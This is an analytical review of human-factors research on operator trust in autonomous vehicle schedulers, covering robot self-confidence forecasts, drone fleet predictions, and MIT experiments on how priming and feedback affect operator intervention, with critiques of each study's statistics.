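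A schedule's projected chance of success has to be interpreted differently from the chance that a recommendation is right. If exactly one of two plans is right and the recommended one has a 25% chance of being right, the operator should choose the other. But a schedule with a 25% chance of completing its mission may still be the best one available, and an operator who rejects it because the number is low could end up with a plan that has only a 10% chance. Projected success can guide the decision only if the screen also shows the chance of success under the current schedule or another realistic alternative.

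## Can a system's forecast of its own performance calibrate trust?

Some autonomous systems can estimate their chance of success before they act, which engineers call self-assessment. The software simulates its plan many times, compares the outcomes with the required result and reports a confidence level. Designers hope that operators will leave the system alone when it is likely to succeed and step in when it isn't. In experiments, people who see such a forecast change how much they rely on the system, but they tend to do so even when the forecast is wrong.

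Early work depended on expert judgement. In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues proposed representing a system's confidence through competency boundaries, the limits of what it can handle. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes the resulting display, the Trust Annunciator Panel, but cites no test of whether it improved operators' decisions. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), experts had to assign confidence values in advance for every scenario the system could meet. This soon becomes impractical, since five conditions with four levels each make 1,024 scenarios. Situations that nobody anticipated would also have no confidence value.

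The alternative is to calculate confidence from information the software already uses for planning. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for this called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its five factors cover how well the software interpreted the task, how closely its model matches reality, how good its planning method is, what outcome to expect and how earlier, similar missions went. By early 2024, researchers had fully implemented and validated only two of these, the planning method and the expected outcome.

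### From simulated missions to a confidence level

Suppose a scheduler must plan how an aircraft and a boat will search a bay within 60 minutes. It simulates its plan 100 times, varying whatever its model treats as uncertain, such as the wind. If 80 runs finish in time, the estimated chance of success is 80%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%. With eight successes in ten runs, the range is about 44% to 97%. More runs narrow the range, but they can't correct a mistake in the model, because every run repeats it.

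The method Conlon and colleagues used also accounts for how far each result falls above or below the requirement. For example, the successful runs might finish 5 minutes early on average and the others 40 minutes late.

| Result | Share of runs | Average margin | Share × margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | 0.8 | 5 minutes early | 4 |
| Late | 0.2 | 40 minutes late | 8 |

The early margin makes up 4 of the 12 points in the last column, so confidence is 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) labels this "bad confidence", although the plan has an 80% chance of meeting its deadline. If the late runs were only 5 minutes late, that chance would be the same, but confidence would be 4 of 5 points, or 0.80, which is labelled "very good". An operator who reads the label as a chance of success could therefore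 reject a plan that would probably meet the deadline. Like a plan score, the label combines a forecast with a preference, here about how much worse a long delay is than a short one.

This example simplifies the published calculation. The formulas printed in the 2022 and 2024 papers can't give a value below the midpoint of the scale. Both studies displayed low-confidence labels, so their software presumably used a different version of them.

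### One robot and a human driver

In a 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, 155 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could abort the mission, and they could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. The map showed only the ground near the robot and the areas it had already explored. Debris could knock the robot off course in automatic mode, and driving into a crater ended the mission in either mode.

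Participants started each mission with 5 bonus points and lost 0.1 points for every manual move, 3 for aborting and 5 for failing. Those who left the robot in automatic mode throughout kept all 5 points if it succeeded and none if it failed, while those who aborted at the start kept 2. Aborting therefore scored higher on average than full automation if the robot's chance of success was below 40%. Driving 30 squares by hand lost as many points as aborting, so participants had a reason to take over only where it mattered.

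On some missions, a sentence above the map showed the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software calculated these labels from 100 simulated runs for one group and picked them at random for another. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. It followed its planned route for some participants and chose about half its moves at random for others. Everyone also completed missions without a confidence report.

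Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none. The paper calls the effect moderate (Cramér's V = 0.22), but its other figures imply a V of about 0.15. Participants also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted missions. Aborting could be the right decision, but it is a different benefit from getting more robots to the goal.

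To measure reliance, the researchers subtracted the participant's moves from the robot's and divided by the total. With 30 automatic moves and 10 manual ones, the result is 0.5. Scores range from −1, when the participant drives the whole mission, to 1, when the robot does. Participants left more of the driving to the robot when the report was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad", and they tended to follow the reports regardless of accuracy. The measure does not show whether they took over in the right places, since ten manual moves around a crater count the same as ten across open ground.

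The calculated reports may also have been too optimistic for the robot that drove erratically, which was the one that most needed supervision. As the paper describes the method, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its planned policy, but this robot did so only half the time.

Two features of the analysis weaken the evidence. As in the 2012 OPS-USERS experiment, the statistical tests treated several missions by the same person as if they came from different people. The researchers also did not test whether random reports led to more failures than calculated ones, so the benefit could come partly from reminding people that they could take over.

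Calculated reports barely changed stated trust, with no significant increase in participants' ratings of the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). The robot's driving performance had a much larger effect, about one standard deviation on both ratings. But average trust is a poor test of calibration, because accurate reports should raise trust on easy missions and lower it on hard ones. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, did find improvements in both performance and trust, according to the 2024 paper.

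*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that found a large effect on trust in a different task, labeling images. People worked with two classifiers, each right 80% of the time. Both classifiers asked for help when their confidence was low, but one used a separate neural network trained to predict whether its label was correct. With that classifier, trust was about 40% higher and team performance about 5% better. Only 16 people took part, in two rounds of eight. They also saw the classifier's label and confidence after every image, so they could quickly learn whether its requests for help made sense, while operators of uncrewed vehicles may wait much longer to find out.

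Some newer work asks more specific questions about trust. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked 101 online participants to judge a robot before it attempted a task. They answered separate questions about whether they were confident it would succeed, would be surprised if it failed, trusted it to work alone, and would improve it first. The answers can show, for example, that someone expects a robot to succeed but wouldn't leave it unsupervised.

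### From one robot to a fleet

The grid experiment is evidence that people act on stated confidence, but scheduling several vehicles is a different task. Operators in OPS-USERS can't take manual control, so a warning helps them only if they can find a better schedule. They also have less time for each vehicle than someone watching one robot.

A forecast for a fleet has to account for how the vehicles' outcomes are related. If four vehicles each have a 90% chance of finishing and their failures are independent, the chance that all four finish is about 66%. If every failure comes from the same storm, that chance could be 90%. The software therefore has to simulate the vehicles together. Even then, a single figure for the fleet does not show which vehicle needs attention.

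Researchers in the UK tested a forecast for a fleet of delivery drones, first with 60 participants in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024). *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) added two experiments, bringing the total to 180 participants. Participants had to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes on a budget of £2,000. Software assigned the deliveries, and participants chose how many drones to use, from three to ten. Each extra drone cost more than the last, so five cost £3.80 a second to run and ten cost £11.30.

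The forecast came from a simplified model that divided the map into eight regions and each drone's battery charge into five levels. During the mission, the software repeatedly simulated the remaining deliveries from the drones' current positions and battery levels. The screen showed the time by which all the parcels had a 99% chance of arriving, colored green, yellow or red depending on how it compared with the deadline. The buttons for adding and removing a drone also showed how each change would affect time and cost, much like a what-if assignment.

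Each experiment compared two conditions, and all 60 participants tried both. One condition used a random forecast on the same screen to check whether any benefit depended on the forecast's accuracy.

| Experiment | Condition | Delivered everything in time | Average time | Average number of drones | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No forecast | 29 of 60 | 329 s | 5.79 | £52.85 |
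| 1 | Calculated forecast | 46 of 60 | 314 s | 6.10 | £52.83 |
| 2A | No forecast | 25 of 60 | 333 s | 5.57 | £51.46 |
| 2A | Random forecast | 46 of 60 | 302 s | 6.45 | £54.40 |
| 2B | Random forecast | 49 of 60 | 297 s | 6.68 | £55.47 |
| 2B | Calculated forecast | 46 of 60 | 313 s | 6.29 | £53.51 |

A random forecast helped operators finish on time about as much as an accurate one, so the benefit seen in the first experiment may not have depended on accuracy. Abioye and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough for operators to manage with only a hint about how the mission was going.

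Another explanation is that the random forecast may have acted as a constant warning to hurry, which improved delivery times but raised costs. It added between 200 and 400 seconds to the current time, so after 160 seconds it always predicted that the mission would miss its six-minute deadline. Operators who believed it had a reason to add drones, and they did use more.

An accurate forecast did seem to save money. In the direct comparison, operators with the calculated forecast used fewer drones and spent about £2 less per delivery than those with the random forecast (p = 0.034). They finished on time and within 10% of the budget in 30 of 60 missions, against 26 with the random forecast, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

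The 99% standard may have limited the savings. A six-minute forecast meant the mission would almost certainly finish earlier. One participant described using the estimate to "hover around the 6-minute mark", which would usually mean paying for more drones than necessary. A display that also showed the most likely finishing time would let operators choose how much safety margin to allow.

The first two experiments also changed two things at once, because the screen without a forecast did not show the cost of adding or removing a drone. None of the three experiments can show whether the forecast calibrated trust. The researchers gave participants a trust questionnaire but left out the results because the answers failed a reliability check. Optional comments suggest that some participants noticed the random forecast's errors. Five of the 20 comments in experiment 2A complained about accuracy,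 compared with one of 20 in the first experiment.

### Updating the forecast during a mission

A forecast made before a mission can go out of date as soon as conditions change. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulated a delivery vehicle that chose the most promising of three destinations. Updating the forecast led to significantly more deliveries when obstacles moved without the software receiving their new positions, but brought no benefit when the obstacles stayed where they were. No people took part, so the test shows only that the updated forecasts contained useful information.

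To save computing time, the software reruns its simulations only when an observation is surprising. It calculates the probability, under its model, of an observation at least as unusual as the one the vehicle made, and in this test it made a new forecast if that probability was below 5%. Suppose the model predicts that a vehicle will have travelled 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the vehicle has travelled 90 metres, the software keeps its forecast, because a deviation at least that large should occur about 32% of the time. At 75 metres the probability is about 1%, so the software simulates the rest of the mission again.

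In the 2024 paper by Conlon and colleagues, each check took about 0.003 seconds, but a new forecast took about 46 seconds, even with only ten simulated runs. That is too slow for an operator who receives a new schedule every 30 seconds. Raising the threshold for surprise made the forecasts more accurate by triggering more updates, but it also used more computing time. A simpler model would reduce the computing time but leave out more detail.

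The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real robot. When a box blocked its path, the screen displayed "very bad confidence", and the supervisor drove the robot around the box. When the supervisor switched back to automatic control, the software made a new forecast and displayed "very good confidence", and the supervisor let the robot continue. The paper's first author was the supervisor in all ten runs, so the demonstration shows that the equipment worked but not that operators would make better decisions with it.

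The drone operators also saw updated forecasts, but the researchers compared them with either no forecast or a random one. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether operators of several vehicles do better with updates than with a single forecast at the start.

### When the situation is outside the model

Updates help only if something the software monitors differs from its prediction. In the earlier example of the flooded coast road, the vehicle's position and speed would match the forecast until it reached the water, so nothing would trigger an update before then.

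Even when the software detects a mismatch, it may not be able to correct the forecast. In one simulation from the 2024 paper, a robot crossed ground that halved its speed, but it had no sensor that could detect the cause. The match between predictions and observations fell to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 when the model included the slow ground. The low score revealed the mismatch, but new simulations would still assume normal speed because they omitted the slow ground. The difference was smaller on a real robot, where unexpected sandbags reduced the match from 0.91 to 0.60.

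The software also has to interpret new obstacles correctly. The real robot identified them from printed tags, which most hazards don't have. Conlon and colleagues point out that some sensors might not distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size, although a robot could drive over the box more easily. Their demonstration screen showed the forecast alongside how well the model matched observations. If the forecast is high but the match is poor, the operator has a reason to check, even if the software can't identify the problem.

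A second model can also correct a system's forecast of its own performance. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich tested this on a simulated navigation task and a robot arm in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*. They measured calibration (whether forecasts of 80% come true 80% of the time) and discriminability (how well the forecasts separate successes from failures). A system that succeeds on 80% of missions and forecasts 80% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help an operator choose when to step in. The second model calibrated forecasts as well as existing methods did, and achieved high discriminability even when the original forecasts discriminated much less well.

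Some errors come from designers' deliberate simplifications. Abioye and colleagues left random drone failures out of their model and assumed perfect communication. The experiment had no random failures either, so omitting them did no harm there. On a real mission, if six drones each had an independent 5% chance of crashing, the chance of losing at least one would be about 26%. The chance of finishing by the displayed time could then be much lower than 99%, and running more simulations would not reveal this, because all six drones would survive in every run.

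## Do operators who expect less of the scheduler intervene more?

Operators start a mission with a belief about how good the scheduler is, and researchers at MIT think this belief affects how often operators intervene. Their argument assumes that the scheduler is good but not optimal. An operator who believes its schedules are the best possible has no reason to look for improvements and will intervene too rarely. One who thinks the schedules are poor may spend the mission correcting them and neglect everything else.

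Suppose an operator loses 1 point by neglecting another task to check a schedule, and gains 10 points by fixing a weakness. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one schedule in ten has a weakness the operator can fix. If the true share is one in five, an operator who believes it is one in a hundred will check too little, while one who believes it is four in five will at first check as much as an operator who knows the truth. But as operators get busier, they lose more by neglecting other tasks. Once the loss reaches 3 points, checking is worthwhile only if more than three schedules in ten have a fixable weakness. An operator who knows the true share would then stop checking, but one who believes it is four in five would continue and lose points on average.

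### How much operators add

The argument fails if operators can't improve on the scheduler. The best evidence that they can is the experiment described earlier, in which Cummings and colleagues compared nine collaborating participants with one operator who approved every plan. That operator usually responded to prompts in under half a second, so those missions show roughly what the scheduler achieves without human judgement.

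The nine collaborators found over 20% more targets at all three intervals between prompts (p < 0.001). They were also the best performers in the experiment, so this shows what good operators can add rather than what a typical operator adds. The comparison also doesn't show what the nine believed about the scheduler.

Clare reports that typical operators, the 30 participants who worked with fixed or adjustable goals in the later experiment, covered an average of 61.7% of the search area. An obedient operator covered 56.2% in one 20-minute mission under the same conditions, so the participants covered about 10% more area. With only one obedient mission for comparison, chance could explain much of that difference.

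### Sixty missions sorted by area searched

Clare used cluster analysis, which groups similar results, to sort the 60 missions from that experiment by total area searched. There were 11 missions with high coverage and 26 with low coverage, and the other 23 fell in between.

In the high-coverage missions, operators requested new schedules more often (p = 0.003), spent less time evaluating them (p = 0.022) and created more search tasks (p < 0.001). They were also less satisfied with the scheduler's plans (p = 0.007). Although they did more, they were not significantly busier (p = 0.125).

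Clare's explanation is that these operators recognised the scheduler's weaknesses early, lowered their trust to a suitable level and compensated for them. They kept using the scheduler. As in the experiment with the nine collaborators, the people who worked closely with the scheduler got the best results, but here they were less pleased with its plans.

To estimate how much operators added, Clare divided the map into 4,150 cells and assumed that vehicles find new cells more slowly as fewer remain unsearched. The search speed in the table is the rate at the start of the mission, when every cell is unsearched.

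| | Obedient operator | 26 low-coverage missions | All 60 missions | 11 high-coverage missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tasks created every two minutes | 0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Estimated search speed, in cells per second | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Area covered | 56% | About 50% | 62% | 77% |

The 50% figure follows from the estimated speed, and the other three are measured results. The table only partly supports the idea that intervening more improves searching. Operators in the low-coverage missions created about 24 search tasks per mission, yet apparently covered less ground than an operator who created none, so creating too few tasks can't explain the difference. The operators may have put the tasks in the wrong places or delayed the vehicles by spending longer on each schedule, or the single obedient mission may have gone unusually well.

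Clare's model of the operator is based on the assumption that anyone who creates fewer than 2.5 search tasks every two minutes does worse than the scheduler alone. If the operator creates no search tasks, the search speed in the model could fall by as much as 1 cell per second. That would mean covering about 42% of the area, well below the 56% that the obedient operator covered.

In the earlier experiment, more frequent new schedules seemed to reduce the area searched under the obedient operator, but here the high-coverage missions had more new schedules. Replanning may have helped here only because it got search tasks to the vehicles, which don't receive a new search task until the operator approves a schedule that includes it. Operators who created more search tasks also replanned more (r = 0.57).

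When Clare grouped the missions by the number of targets found instead of area searched, the operators' actions did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions. Each mission had only ten targets, so this measure is coarse and could have missed a real difference. But the purpose of searching was to find targets, so a link that appears only for area is less useful to a designer.

### Does low satisfaction mean low trust?

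Across the 60 missions, operators who were less satisfied with the scheduler's plans tended to create more search tasks (a correlation of −0.394). This is the most direct evidence that less trusting operators intervene more, but the link is moderate, accounting for about 16% of the variation. If the missions were independent, the true correlation would probably lie between −0.16 and −0.59. But each operator ran two missions, and if the 60 missions were only as informative as 30 independent ones, the range would widen to between −0.04 and −0.66.

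Operators rated their satisfaction only after each mission, so the ratings reflect their opinion of what the scheduler had already done rather than trust, which is an expectation about what it will do. An operator may dislike the search plans but still trust the scheduler to track targets, or may think its plans are competent but aimed at the wrong goals.

Intervening may also have caused the dissatisfaction. Suppose two operators start with the same trust in the scheduler, but one opens 40 schedules and tries to add tasks to many of them, while the other opens 15. The first will see more omitted tasks and more failed attempts to add them, and may therefore give a lower rating. Skill could produce the same pattern, because a skilled operator may notice more flaws and also know where to send the vehicles.

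Satisfaction was lower in the high-coverage missions, but it should have been higher if operators had just rated the plans by how well the mission went.

Comparing the two extreme groups probably makes the link between dissatisfaction and good searching look stronger than it is. When Clare included all the missions, differences in area covered across ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Clare also pooled operators whose schedulers had different objective functions. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between those schedulers, but the need for search tasks may have, since some operators could tell the scheduler to favour covering new ground.

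Asking operators about their trust before and during a mission would show whether the doubt or the intervention came first. Deliberately changing their trust, as Clare did in a later experiment, would be even better.

### The gap between expected and perceived performance

Clare explains changes in intervention through a feedback loop. The operator starts out expecting the vehicles to cover new ground at a certain rate and compares that with the rate they seem to achieve. If the operator expects 4 cells per second and perceives 3, the gap is 25%. The gap gradually lowers trust, and lower trust leads the operator to create more search tasks. If these work, coverage speeds up and the gap closes. Meanwhile, the expectation drifts towards what the operator sees, so an operator can get used to a slow search and stop trying to improve it.

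On this account, operators who doubt the scheduler will intervene more from the start, while those who think the vehicles can't cover much ground will be satisfied with a slow search and intervene less. When Clare fitted the model to the data, the high-coverage group had the lowest estimated initial trust, and the low-coverage group had the lowest estimated initial expectation of performance. Operators may therefore do best when they set a high standard for the mission and doubt that the scheduler can reach it without help.

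However, the experiment did not measure these beliefs. The fitting software adjusted six settings for each group, including initial trust and expectations, until the model's results resembled the data. The model then closely reproduced the area covered over time, with an R² of about 0.98 for each group, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weak evidence about trust, because coverage rises quickly and then levels off in almost any mission as the vehicles run out of new ground. Even with trust switched off, the part of the model that calculates coverage matched the obedient operator's mission better still, with an R² of 0.99.

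The model was much less successful at predicting when operators would intervene, which is what the loop is meant to explain.

| Rate over the mission | All missions | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating search tasks (R²) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Requesting new schedules (R²) | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The model did reproduce the higher average rate of intervention in the high-coverage group. It also matched search tasks better in a separate experiment with 31 operators, where R² was 0.78 when prompts came every 30 seconds and 0.96 when they came every 45 seconds. But those missions lasted ten minutes, so each curve had only about five two-minute averages to match, and Clare refitted the settings to the new data. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that a gap in expectations caused the changes.

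The loop also requires operators to notice how well the vehicles are doing. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) found that people controlling a robot swarm on a search mission tended to base decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics, because its performance was hard to perceive. The problem may be smaller in OPS-USERS, where the map shows which areas the vehicles have searched, but operators still have to judge whether progress is fast or slow.

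### When intervening stops helping

Intervening more often does not always bring better results. *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analysed a simulated search for 34 victims in a building. Pairs of operators monitored 24 robots, which searched automatically unless an operator took manual control. The researchers divided 137 of the 144 trials into three groups by how often operators took over, and left out seven with unusual patterns.

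Operators who rarely took control found significantly fewer victims than the others. Those who took control most often did no better than those who did so moderately often. They reported more time pressure, but their overall workload ratings were not significantly higher.

Operators also spent more time driving robots in later trials. Many said in interviews that they could not trust the automatic planner, because robots kept returning to places they had already explored. Gao and colleagues conclude that operators lost trust and therefore intervened more. But the building's layout was the same in all three trials, so operators may also have driven more because they had learned their way around. As in the 60 missions, the researchers inferred the role of trust from what people did and said afterwards.

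That study shows diminishing returns rather than harm. The experiment by Cummings and colleagues provides some evidence that very frequent replanning is harmful. The nine collaborators covered less ground (p = 0.002) and found fewer targets (p = 0.046) when prompts came every 30 seconds than when they came every 120 seconds. The same people worked at both intervals, in varying order, so differences in ability can't explain this result.

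Overload does not obviously explain the result either, since the collaborators were busy for an average of 44% of the mission, and this did not differ significantly between intervals. The cause may instead be that each new plan cuts into the vehicles' search time. If so, an operator could do harm by replanning too often, even with plenty of attention to spare.

Overload is more plausible in the 31-operator experiment that Clare used to test the model. The vehicles moved five times as fast as in the 60 missions, and there were twice as many targets. When prompts came every 30 seconds, operators were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission, a level that earlier studies had linked to worse performance. They requested new schedules more often than with prompts every 45 seconds, but their results were no better. Overload may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra schedules,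 or there may have been no benefit.

Clare's model predicts that operator overload can reinforce itself. Poor results lower the operator's trust, the operator works harder to correct them, and the extra work makes each correction less effective. In one simulation, this cycle began when the operator was busy about 80% of the time. But the result depends on the model's assumption that interventions lose value when the operator is busy more than 70% of the time and become worthless at 100%, so it doesn't show that the cycle occurs in real operators. Some may avoid it, since Clare, Maere and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that operators kept their workload moderate by regulating how they switched between tasks.

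Intervening too soon can also be a mistake. Clare cites work by Walker and colleagues on "neglect benevolence", the idea that a robot swarm may need time to settle before an operator gives it another command. An operator who distrusts the swarm may see its unsettled movements as a failure and intervene again before the first command has taken effect.

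## What happens when operators' expectations are deliberately changed?

If doubting a scheduler makes operators intervene more, changing their expectations should change both how often they intervene and how much ground the vehicles cover. Clare tested this in OPS-USERS with 48 MIT students and researchers, aged 23 on average, five of whom had military experience. After a tutorial and a practice session, each person ran two 20-minute missions. Clare primed participants in two ways, giving them information meant to raise or lower their trust or expectations, and also delayed some of their feedback.

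### Quotations, a reference line and a delay

The first kind of priming was a short passage given to some participants after training. Sixteen people read six favourable comments by operators from the 2012 experiment on choosing goals, sixteen read six unfavourable comments, and sixteen read no passage. The favourable group also read that 87% of operators had found the scheduler fast enough, while the unfavourable group read that 53% had disagreed with its plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand.

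The comments were genuine, but the favourable passage praised the scheduler's speed and ease of use, while the unfavourable one criticised how it assigned tasks. One favourable comment came from an operator who usually just accepted the scheduler's plan. An unfavourable comment described tasks being left out while vehicles seemed idle. The passages therefore gave participants hints about what to do, as well as reasons to trust or doubt the scheduler.

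The second kind of priming used the performance plot. Instead of plan scores, it now showed the area covered so far in blue and a reference line in red. The red line ended at 53.2% coverage for half the participants and at 76.6% for the other half. The training materials described this line as the average for previous users, but the two versions came from the low-coverage and high-coverage missions of the 2012 experiment, in which the overall average was 61.7%.

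The delay affected only the blue line, which ran 120 seconds late in one of each participant's two missions. Some participants had the delayed mission first, and others had it second.

Every two minutes, participants used a small window to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler.

### What the model predicted

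Before the experiment, Clare used the model of trust and intervention from the previous section to predict how much area the vehicles would cover. For the quotations, Clare assumed that readers' trust would shift by as much as the writers' satisfaction had differed from the average. Satisfaction had been 12% above average among the favourable writers and 23% below average among the unfavourable ones.

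| Condition | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable quotations | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| No quotations | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Unfavourable quotations | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| Low reference line | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| High reference line | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Plot without delay | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Plot with delay | 63.1% | 65.1% |

Neither priming with quotations (p = 0.984) nor priming with the reference line (p = 0.961) changed coverage significantly, and the missions with the delay covered more ground.

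Operators could affect coverage. The 48 participants averaged 63.0%, which is 12% more than the 56.2% covered by the obedient operator described earlier, and the best mission reached 85.0%. Coverage was higher than the obedient operator's in 80 of the 96 missions and lower in the other 16.

The experiment was large enough to count against some of the predictions but not to rule out smaller effects. Unfavourable quotations were predicted to raise coverage by 8.3 points compared with favourable ones. The observed difference was 0.5 points, and allowing for some similarity between a person's two missions, the data are consistent with a true gain of up to about 6 points. The predicted gain from the reference line was 4.8 points, and the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 4 points in either direction.

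As in the 2012 experiment, many of the other tests are based on the number of missions rather than the number of people, so their p-values are too small. This affects most of the ratings during and after missions, the response times, and the counts of mistaken attacks. The tests of coverage, time spent tracking targets, and trust before and after the missions are correctly based on the number of people.

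The summary of results contains 65 tests, covering 24 measures and the three changes. Twelve have p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about three, so most of the twelve are probably real effects, but nearly all concern opinions and response times rather than mission results.

### The quotations changed trust but not coverage

Favourable quotations raised trust. Unfavourable ones appeared to lower it slightly, but the difference from the group without quotations was not significant at any stage. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

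| Trust rating | Favourable | None | Unfavourable | Gap between favourable and unfavourable, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first mission (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 5.44 | 5.13 | 1.3 |
| During the missions (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.82 | 4.46 | 1.0 |
| After both missions (−28 to 44) | 15.3 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The effect is clearest in the first rating, where trust was 14% higher after favourable quotations than after none (p = 0.010). During the missions, the difference between the favourable and unfavourable groups is large enough to remain statistically significant if each person, rather than each mission, is treated as one observation, but the difference between the favourable group and the group without quotations might not be.

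By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.371), and Clare concludes that the effects of priming do not last. The effects may only have shrunk, since the groups were still in the same order. The final measure was also a different questionnaire, the twelve-item checklist described earlier, so the three rows are not strictly comparable. But it would make sense for experience to outweigh a few quotations. Trust fell during the missions, and 42% of participants said they had come to trust the scheduler less, while 17% said they had come to trust it more.

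Trust differed between the quotation groups, but satisfaction with the scheduler's plans did not (p = 0.585). The 2012 experiment had to use satisfaction as a proxy for trust. If trust can rise without a rise in satisfaction, the link between low satisfaction and frequent intervention is weaker evidence about trust than it seemed.

The trust ratings during missions also show why the correlational evidence was persuasive. Clare compared 17 missions with high coverage (75.6% on average) and 15 with low coverage (49.6%). Trust started fairly low and stayed there in the high-coverage missions, but started higher and then fell in the low-coverage ones (p = 0.006 for the difference in pattern). This fits the idea that good operators recognise the scheduler's weaknesses early. However, when the quotations changed the trust of people chosen at random, coverage did not change accordingly. Skilled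 operators may be more sceptical, in which case making other people more sceptical would not give them the same skill.

### Mistaken attacks after unfavourable quotations

Reading unfavourable quotations may have done some harm. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked a hostile one when the orders forbade it. Eleven of those missions belonged to the 16 people who had read the quotations.

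This result is fairly robust even though the original test counts missions rather than people. At least six people must have been responsible for the eleven missions, and at most three for the remaining three. If exactly nine people made mistakes, chance would put six or more of them in the unfavourable group only about 3% of the time. But mistaken attacks were one of many measures, and Clare had not predicted the difference, so the result needs confirming.

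The thesis favours the explanation that these operators had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood an order. They took an average of 19.8 seconds to answer a chat question in the fifth minute, compared with 12.3 in the favourable group, and 26.9 seconds in the eleventh minute, compared with 18.4. However, the group without quotations was just as slow in the eleventh minute (27.4 seconds) and made few mistaken attacks. The share of time operators were busy also did not differ significantly between the groups.

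Frustration with the scheduler is another possibility. Clare also suggests that people who expected a poor result may have caused one, though all participants knew that following the orders counted towards a prize for the best performance. Area coverage alone would not have revealed the problem.

### A reference line that most operators could not reach

The high line was meant to make operators expect more of the system, notice that it was falling short, and intervene more often. They did notice, rating the system's performance at 4.88 on average, compared with 5.31 in the low-line group. But they did not intervene more often, and their trust in the scheduler did not differ significantly from that of the low-line group (p = 0.395).

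Their expectations were also lower, at 5.36 compared with 5.73, although the line was meant to raise them. The wording of the question may partly explain this. When asked how well they "expect" the system to be performing, people can answer with the standard it should meet or with a prediction. An operator who has seen results below the line for ten minutes may still think 76.6% is the proper standard but predict another poor result.

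By chance, the low-line group also had a larger number of frequent video-game players, who tended to rate both performance and expectations higher. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from this imbalance rather than the line.

The effect on confidence was much stronger. After each mission, participants rated their confidence in their own performance from 1 to 5. The average was 2.88 with the low line and 2.02 with the high one, which is 30% lower. This difference would be significant even if each person's two ratings counted as one. In written comments, 79% of the high-line group mentioned frustration or pressure to improve, compared with 13% of the low-line group. In the low-line group, 46% wrote that the plot made them feel good or that they were doing well, and nobody in the high-line group did.

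Both groups covered about the same area but received opposite feedback. Operators with the high line finished about 13 points below it on average, while those with the low line finished about 10 points above theirs. The low line was below the 56.2% that the scheduler achieved without active guidance, so an operator could beat it just by approving plans.

Participants reacted to the line in different ways. One operator below the high line kept changing plans to raise the blue line, while another wrote, "I gave up trying to use [the performance plot]". In the low-line group, one person suspected they had "slacked off", and another switched from searching to tracking once coverage looked safe. Opposite reactions like these could cancel out in the averages. Although 58% of all participants said the plot had changed their behaviour, recorded actions did not differ significantly between the two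 groups.

Towards the end of the mission, the high-line group responded faster to two requests. They answered a chat question in 12.1 seconds on average, compared with 18.7, and created a search task that headquarters had asked for in 20.6 seconds, compared with 32.7. They may have been trying harder, or, as Clare suggests, they may have turned to the chat window because they had given up on improving the search.

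After the failed prediction, Clare ran the model again with a smaller increase in expectations, 13% instead of 56%, and reports that the new prediction matched the results. The 13% came from the same experiment, so this is not an independent test. It was also a difference between the groups in the gap between expected and perceived performance, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.753). Expectations themselves were about 6% lower with the high line. Coverage was almost the same in both groups, so any version of the model that predicted a small effect would have matched the results.

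A line at the true average of about 62% might have worked better, because operators could have moved above or below it through their own efforts. Clare recommends testing a more achievable line.

### What the delay did

Seeing the plot two minutes late seemed to make operators less aware of what was happening. When intelligence reports revealed whether unknown targets were hostile or friendly, participants correctly relabelled 71.4% of the ones they had found without the delay and 52.6% with it (p = 0.002). Each mission had four unknown targets, so the difference was less than one target per mission.

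It is unclear why a late coverage graph would make people worse at relabelling targets. The graph contained no information about targets, and the thesis reports no significant difference in what operators did. A grey overlay on the map, which most participants never turned off, also showed which areas the vehicles had searched.

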